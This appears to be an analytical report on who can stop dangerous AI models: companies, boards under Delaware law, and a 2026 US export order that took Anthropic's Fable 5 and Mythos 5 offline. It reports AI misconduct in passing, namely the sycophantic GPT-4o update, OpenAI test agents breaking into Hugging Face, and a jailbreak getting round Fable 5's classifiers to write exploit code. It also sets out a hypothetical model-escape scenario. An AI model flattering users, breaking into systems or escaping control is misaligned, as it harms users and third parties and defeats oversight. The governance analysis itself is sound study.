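| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | 16 hours after release | Embarrassment and the loss of a free experiment | Intense: its offensive posts were public |
| Meta's science model Galactica, 2022 | Public demo offline after three days | Loss of a free demo | Strong criticism from scientists |
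| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Rollback began about three days after release | Small: users went back to the previous version | Widespread complaints from users |
| Anthropic's live internet access for internal evaluations, 2026 | Suspended within 83 days of the false police tip | Less realistic testing, but no product withdrawn | Some, after a summer of similar incidents |

Galactica wrote fluent scientific text that was often false. Meta removed the demo but left the model available to researchers, which was one of the milder forms of shutdown. The GPT-4o update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could hurt them. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before release, but that it released the update anyway because tests with users, an early commercial signal, looked good.

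The first three cases support the "bad business" reply, since the fault was obvious to users and the companies acted within days. But stopping cost the companies little each time. We can't infer from these cases what a company would do if its product brought in billions and harmed people who didn't use it.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a harder test because it cost more. OpenAI had found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring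 uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

This is better evidence of restraint than deleting a chatbot. Still, OpenAI acted only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. The danger led OpenAI to delay the product but not to abandon it. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

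None of these companies gave up a major source of revenue unprompted, and there is no clear example of another AI company doing so. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, but the business was small and the decision came during nationwide protests over policing. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model in August 2025, but users objected so strongly that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In June 2026, Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 before the US government ordered it to.

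The record is biased, because a company that cancels a dangerous product before launch may never tell anyone. Real sacrifices could therefore be missing from it. The withdrawal of a popular product is less likely to be missing, because customers would notice.

### Promises to pause

A company could try to solve the problem by promising in advance that it will stop, before it knows how much stopping will cost. Anthropic's safety framework once looked like such a promise. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the older versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

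Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. The policy now promises delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
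- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has not promised to pause in a close race against careless rivals, which is where the race models predict the most danger. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation, though it can still pause whenever it likes.

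The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who pushed for it, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. The defence accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. If that is right, the old promise was never as firm as readers thought, which is a reason to trust other companies' promises less too.

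OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives a firmer instruction to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

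Astra was the first real test of the framework's Critical level. OpenAI paused many of the model's workloads but let some training and evaluation continue under its strictest security rules, and it said it would revise the framework. The Critical level changed what the company did but left it plenty of room to decide how much to stop.

Google DeepMind has promised less. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, said that the company's response to a dangerous capability may involve pausing deployment or development. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

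### Agreeing to stop together

If rivals are the obstacle, companies could agree on limits that apply to all of them. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, as a measure for such limits (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

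OpenAI's proposal would go further than the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each developer still gains as much from going faster as before. OpenAI's proposal is meant to address this, but it would need a measure that companies can't easily cheat. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

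Another obstacle is competition law, which stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell because such agreements usually hurt customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that the case rests on public statements by the companies' leaders in favour of slowing down (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim may well fail, since leaders can say similar things in public without making a deal. The lawsuit could still make company lawyers nervous about any meeting where a real deal might emerge.

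A company may legally stop its system alone, but that is when it loses the most and achieves the least. Stopping jointly with other companies carries legal risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit imposed by the government would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

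Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this helps explain why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A common rule can spare each of them from choosing between safety and keeping up. An executive can therefore consistently ask for rules while racing without them, though that does not prove that any particular executive is sincere.

### Should a leading company close itself?

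*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company need not wait for the others to close, and that its closure would be a signal to governments and rivals. It says developers who argue that someone else would build the technology anyway are ignoring how people would react if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone.

If the most careful company closed, it could no longer do safety research. One author doubts that this research is reducing the risk much, and proposes that the company instead spend its whole budget on safety and coordination until the money runs out. Much of that work could use existing models.

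Commenters suggested that a rival could tell investors that a competitor had closed out of fear of how powerful AI had become, and that the rival's own new safety technique made it the one to back. They said customers would move to that rival, which might be less careful, and people might decide that the company had closed because it was losing. One commenter expected the US government to demand the weights, chips and research of a company like Google if it tried to close, though another gave about even odds that the government would step in.

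The race models give some support for closing a company even if the public is indifferent. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when fewer companies share the same resources, they put less of those resources into speed, so the risk falls even if rivals hire the departing company's staff and buy its chips. But that result concerns the number of companies, while the critics worry about losing the most careful one. If the departing company held the others to a higher standard, its departure could cancel the benefit.

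A profit-seeking firm would almost never take this advice, because stopping would mean losing the entire company. The author thinks the chance of this happening is minimal. Some commenters preferred that a developer keep selling its current models but stop training more powerful ones. That would preserve its revenue for a while, although customers would gradually leave for better models. It would not address any danger in the models already on sale.

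The author also asks companies that would close later but not now to say what would make them close and how anyone could know they would follow through. None of the three safety frameworks names a condition for closing the company.

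## Whether a board can stop a system that managers want to run

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. A majority of directors could order a model taken offline without asking shareholders, customers or the chief executive. But the order might not last. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later.

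### From a warning to a lasting order

Directors first have to hear about the danger. Most of them have other jobs, and they learn about the company mainly from the managers they might need to overrule. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT came out in 2022, later said the directors had learned of the launch from Twitter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger oversight of OpenAI, found no public record of whether anyone warned the company's directors about its test agents before the Hugging Face break-in.

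The directors then have to vote, and a few allies of the chief executive can be enough to block a shutdown. OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, so a majority against those two required all four of the other directors. Anthropic had seven board seats in early October 2026, one of them vacant, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. He would therefore have decided a three-to-three vote on withdrawing a model.

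A board that orders a shutdown needs someone else to carry it out, because directors rarely know how to switch off a model. The board can fire managers who refuse, and if two people both claim to be in charge, Delaware's Court of Chancery can decide between them. That court is fast by legal standards, but a contested case can still take weeks.

Finally, the board has to maintain its decision under pressure. Staff can threaten to leave, business partners can withdraw money or computing power, and shareholders may be able to replace the directors. A shutdown that the board reverses after four days might still interrupt an attack in progress, but it would achieve much less against a model that remains dangerous.

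### What the law asks of directors

Suppose a board withdraws a model after a briefing from security staff, the company loses $500 million, and shareholders sue. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith, informed themselves properly and honestly believed they were serving the company. The judge will not rule on whether the withdrawal was wise. To overcome the presumption, the shareholders would need to show something like a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in how the directors informed themselves.

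A board acting in an emergency might worry about that last point. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with almost no documents. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies now do. Directors who switch off a model after seeing one evening's evidence therefore take little personal legal risk.

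The same rule protects directors who hear the evidence and let the model run. They lose that protection if they never try to find out about serious dangers, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, so they seldom win, but two cases about deadly products got past the first stage:

- Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let their case proceed.
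- Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim about aircraft safety after the two 737 MAX crashes. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that senior managers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. A manager who deliberately kept a grave warning from the board could breach that duty.

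Safety is surely as central to a frontier AI company as hygiene is to an ice cream maker, so these cases give directors good reason to set up a reliable way of hearing about dangerous models, but much less reason to shut one down. Delaware judges apply the duty of oversight most readily when directors ignored violations of the law, and they are reluctant to punish directors for business risks that turned out badly. A company may not be breaking any law by running a dangerous model. Even when it is, its board can often meet its duty with a sincere response short of a shutdown.

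### The claim that directors must maximise profit

In practice, a board can lawfully stop a dangerous product that makes money, despite the common claim that directors' legal duty to maximise profit forbids it. Such a product can bring lawsuits, new regulation and a ruined reputation, so directors can nearly always argue that withdrawing it serves shareholders in the long run. The business judgment rule stops a court from second-guessing that argument. Directors are also not allowed to break the law for profit.

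Courts have sometimes ruled against company leaders who put other goals ahead of shareholders' returns. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a larger dividend after Henry Ford made clear that he wanted to spread the company's benefits to workers and customers, but it refused to interfere with his plans to expand the business. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at the classified-ads site Craigslist because the company's leaders had used it to protect a community-service culture, with no real benefit to shareholders.

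These cases are a problem for directors who openly give up shareholders' money without offering a business reason. That could include a board that closed a healthy company purely as a warning to humanity, but it would not include one that withdrew a single hazardous model.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, directors have an incentive to put shareholders' finances first, even if the law allows them to do otherwise.

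When a company becomes a public benefit corporation, its directors' legal duties change more than their incentives. They must balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This leaves no serious doubt that a board may give up profit to protect strangers, but it does not require the board to do so. While OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation, Not For Private Gain pointed out that directors of such a company need not put its mission above everything else unless its charter says so.

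### Who can sue a board

| Type of company | For stopping a system | For letting it run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Shareholders, on the company's behalf, if they can show bad faith |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | As above, plus larger shareholders who say the board got the balance wrong | The same |
| OpenAI | The same | The same, plus the attorneys general of Delaware and California, through its nonprofit |

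People harmed by a model can sue the company, but they can't sue its directors for neglecting their duties to the company. Shareholders can bring a Caremark claim against the directors on the company's behalf, but any money they win goes to the company, not to the victims.

At a listed public benefit corporation, shareholders can bring the claim about balance if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November 2026, so a fairly small group of worried investors could qualify to sue. They would probably lose, because directors legally meet their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve.

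OpenAI is unusual because public officials can hold some of its directors to account. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could in principle intervene if the nonprofit's safety committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Neither attorney general has tried this.

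### OpenAI in November 2023

The directors who fired Altman had about as much legal freedom as directors can have. They ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI had told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

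On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Steve Newman's Second Thoughts article describes what led up to this, based partly on press reports and rumour. According to him, three directors had concluded that they could not govern Altman but lacked the votes to remove him. Then Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed to join them, reportedly because he was upset that the company had moved computing chips from safety research to commercial work. The others feared he would change his mind, so they acted quickly and in secret. They did not win over key people beforehand, and they never gave a convincing explanation.

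Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The signers included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman. Many were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake. Newman notes that senior employees were about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the deal would have collapsed without Altman.

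According to the employees' letter, the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". That may well have been a correct reading of the directors' legal duties, but acting on it would have left them in charge of a company with hardly anyone to run it. On the Tuesday night they agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that people still dispute exactly what happened.

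The episode shows that a board can have full authority and still lose. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the board had acted within its broad discretion. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to stop one. WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not driven the firing. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, said that the firing was not over any specific disagreement about safety.

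One commenter on Newman's article thinks he drew the wrong lesson. The commenter says many people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it when no good reason emerged. If that's right, directors who could show logs of a model attacking hospitals would have a much better chance of keeping their staff's support.

A chief executive can also take his colleagues to a rival, while a withdrawn model stays under the company's control and can return once the company has fixed it. But employees fought hard in 2023 to save one share sale, and permanently losing a flagship model could cost them far more. Resistance to a short, well-explained withdrawal would therefore probably be weaker than it was in 2023, and resistance to a permanent one stronger.

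### Who controls the directors now

| Company | Who can remove its directors | Direct power to halt a model, outside management and the company's own board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation at any time, or shareholders within limits | The foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | A trust for the majority of seats; the founders control the vote on the rest | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None, unless he steps in as controlling shareholder |
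| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, acting together | None, unless they step in in the same way |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | None, unless he steps in in the same way |

#### OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the Group's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore halt a release without firing anyone, an option that was not part of the 2023 board's fight with Altman.

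The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said there had been no pushback. This is encouraging, but delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on the model yet and the public may never hear about the delay.

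The memorandum does not specify whether the committee can withdraw a model that is already on sale or stop an internal test, as the Hugging Face case required. The committee's general power to require "mitigation measures" might cover both. A 2024 board document describes its authority more fully, but OpenAI has not published it. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

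The foundation's power to fire the Group's directors is also weaker than it seems, because most of the foundation's directors sit on the Group's board and would lose those seats if they dismissed the whole board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the Group's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review, he is one of only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also serve as directors of the Group.

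Shareholders would struggle to punish the Group's directors for stopping a model. They can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the foundation picks the replacements. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the foundation's stake at 26% at the restructuring, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and that of employees and other investors at 47%. If every share carries one vote, opponents of the foundation would need about 90% of all the other shares to remove a director, so they would need Microsoft's support.

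#### Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They elect and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a model that managers wanted to run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act.

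The trustees can ask for the information they reasonably need. But the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's lawyers. They add that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement is still not public, so outsiders can't check whether it could.

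When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a jointly owned company. Ordinary investors therefore can't vote out the board for withdrawing a profitable model, which removes one of the pressures that OpenAI's directors faced. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A co-founder and his staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar alliance at Anthropic might be able to defeat its board by voting.

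#### Companies under a founder or parent

Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Page and Brin have together held slightly more than half at Alphabet in recent years. Their shares carry extra votes, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes as common in technology companies. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets many large companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they sue on the company's behalf.

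Any of these boards could lawfully vote to stop a model, but the founders could then replace the directors, so the outcome depends on what one or two people believe. A founder who was worried about a model could easily stop it without fearing investors.

A subsidiary's board is weaker still, because the parent company can usually replace it at any time. Google DeepMind's managers spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, partly because of concerns about who should control powerful AI, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Alphabet can therefore decide whether to run or stop DeepMind's models, and DeepMind has no independent board that could overrule a decision to keep running them.

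### Whether directors would act in time

Newman expects people in charge to put off a shutdown partly because it would immediately hurt people they know, such as colleagues, customers and shareholders. Everyone on Earth would benefit, but only by avoiding a disaster that might not have happened anyway. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and all seven people on board died. If they had delayed, they could not have pointed to an explosion to show that the delay was justified.

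Newman also describes how NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad in 2022 as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch schedule. Managers kept finding reasons to believe the forecast was acceptable, and by the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket. An AI company's board could similarly wait too long to stop a system by asking for one more day of analysis.

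Newman would give the decision to a truly independent group, probably in government, with clear criteria and a rehearsed shutdown procedure. His model is the range safety officer, who decides when to destroy a failing rocket. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen discuss a milder option, requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. OpenAI's committee is already close to this, but it belongs to a foundation with a large financial interest in the company. The foundation also gets extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warns could bias the committee towards speed.

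The contrary argument is that directors would stop if the danger were clear enough, because they would die too. In a hypothetical case, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tells Alphabet's board that his next training run will probably produce AGI and that OpenAI will get there first if he waits. His engineers estimate a 50% chance that the model will escape. Half of escapes would cause human extinction and the other half a lesser catastrophe. The board can proceed, with a 50% chance of owning the most powerful company in history and a 25% chance that everyone dies, or wait until the model is safer.

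Most directors probably would not go ahead. To do so, they would have to be extremely tolerant of risk, talk themselves out of believing the risk estimates, or not mind AI replacing humanity. Firms usually leave harm to strangers out of their calculations, but here the directors and their families would be among the victims. This is a good reason to doubt that competition makes stopping impossible.

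No board is likely to get such a clear briefing. Engineers will disagree about the risk, warnings may never reach the board, and nobody will know exactly what rivals are doing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the newest member of OpenAI's safety committee, put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these as subjective estimates, and they cover the whole industry. A director who shares his view has good reason to want a slowdown, but a colleague who wants to wait for better evidence will find a 4% estimate much easier to argue with than a 25% one.

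## How a government emergency order took two AI models offline in 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic take two models offline about a day after hearing that one of them might be dangerous. Officials had first asked the company to withdraw that model, but the company had not done so. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

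Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests.

### Relations before the order

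Anthropic and the administration were already fighting. Early in 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which no US business had been labelled before, and this shut its models out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts with mixed results. MeriTalk reported in April that the company could still work with other agencies but not the Pentagon.

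Security officials also worried about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms firm, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

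On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. Its action therefore did not contradict the order's wording, though companies could reasonably have expected something gentler.

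### From a phone call to a shutdown

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to one of them |
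| 12 June, 1pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Users lost access to the models |
| 26 June | Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 |

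The government seems to have learned of the jailbreak partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a different version from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

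Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He warned of civil and criminal penalties. He did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

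The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico the controls were a last resort. Anthropic's side says the government gave no sign that it saw a national security threat before setting the 90-minute deadline. Both sides say Amodei argued against withdrawal. Training and testing a new safeguard takes far longer than 90 minutes, so by the afternoon the only way to satisfy the government was to withdraw the models.

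### The legal basis

Lutnick used an export control directive, a government order that forbids giving foreigners access to a technology without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau usually publishes its rules, but it can also send one company a private letter requiring a licence for certain exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

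The law allows such an order without a hearing because a warning would give an exporter time to ship the goods. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 law from most of the procedures that other agencies must follow and from the usual form of court review.

Access by a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export because the person can take what they learn home. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a visiting foreign engineer, the regulations treat the disclosure as a "deemed export" to the engineer's own country. The regulations don't count US permanent residents as foreign.

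Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for an item at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

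It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users type prompts and get answers but never see the weights or source code. The bureau itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

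The government could reply that access to a model can leak some of the technology, because a foreign company could send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with difficulty, and the regulations still don't treat sharing finished software as a deemed export. The government could also reply, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block every answer, the government would have to show that the company's filters don't work.

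Rozenshtein, writing before the letter leaked, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock probably has the stronger argument, given the bureau's earlier advice.

Anthropic negotiated, though it could have applied for a licence, or sued on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution's protection of free speech. A lawsuit could have taken months with the models offline, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to avoid open hostility. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, did sue. On 23 June it asked a federal court to cancel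 the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little left to block.

### Dangers that export law would not reach

An export order can only keep a model away from foreigners. This one shut down Fable 5 for Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A company that had checked its users' citizenship could have obeyed the same order and kept serving most of its US customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, has advised businesses to work out which staff are foreign nationals and which tools call such models. If developers start checking nationality too, the next such order may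 leave the model running.

That would be good enough against a foreign spy, but it would do little about an American criminal using the same jailbreak, and almost nothing about a model that causes harm by itself. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a letter like Lutnick's could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from using the models, but their American colleagues could have continued the tests. Such a letter might even have made things worse, because, as Rozenshtein notes, this kind of control can lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks after imposing it.

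The president's other main economic emergency power, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has a similar limit. The act, which is the basis for most US sanctions, requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. It also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the act is an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

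In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set rules on remote access to chips rather than AI models. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It also formally rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of model weights. A regular power to block dangerous models would need new legislation, such as the bill that DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes.

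### How dangerous Fable 5 was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

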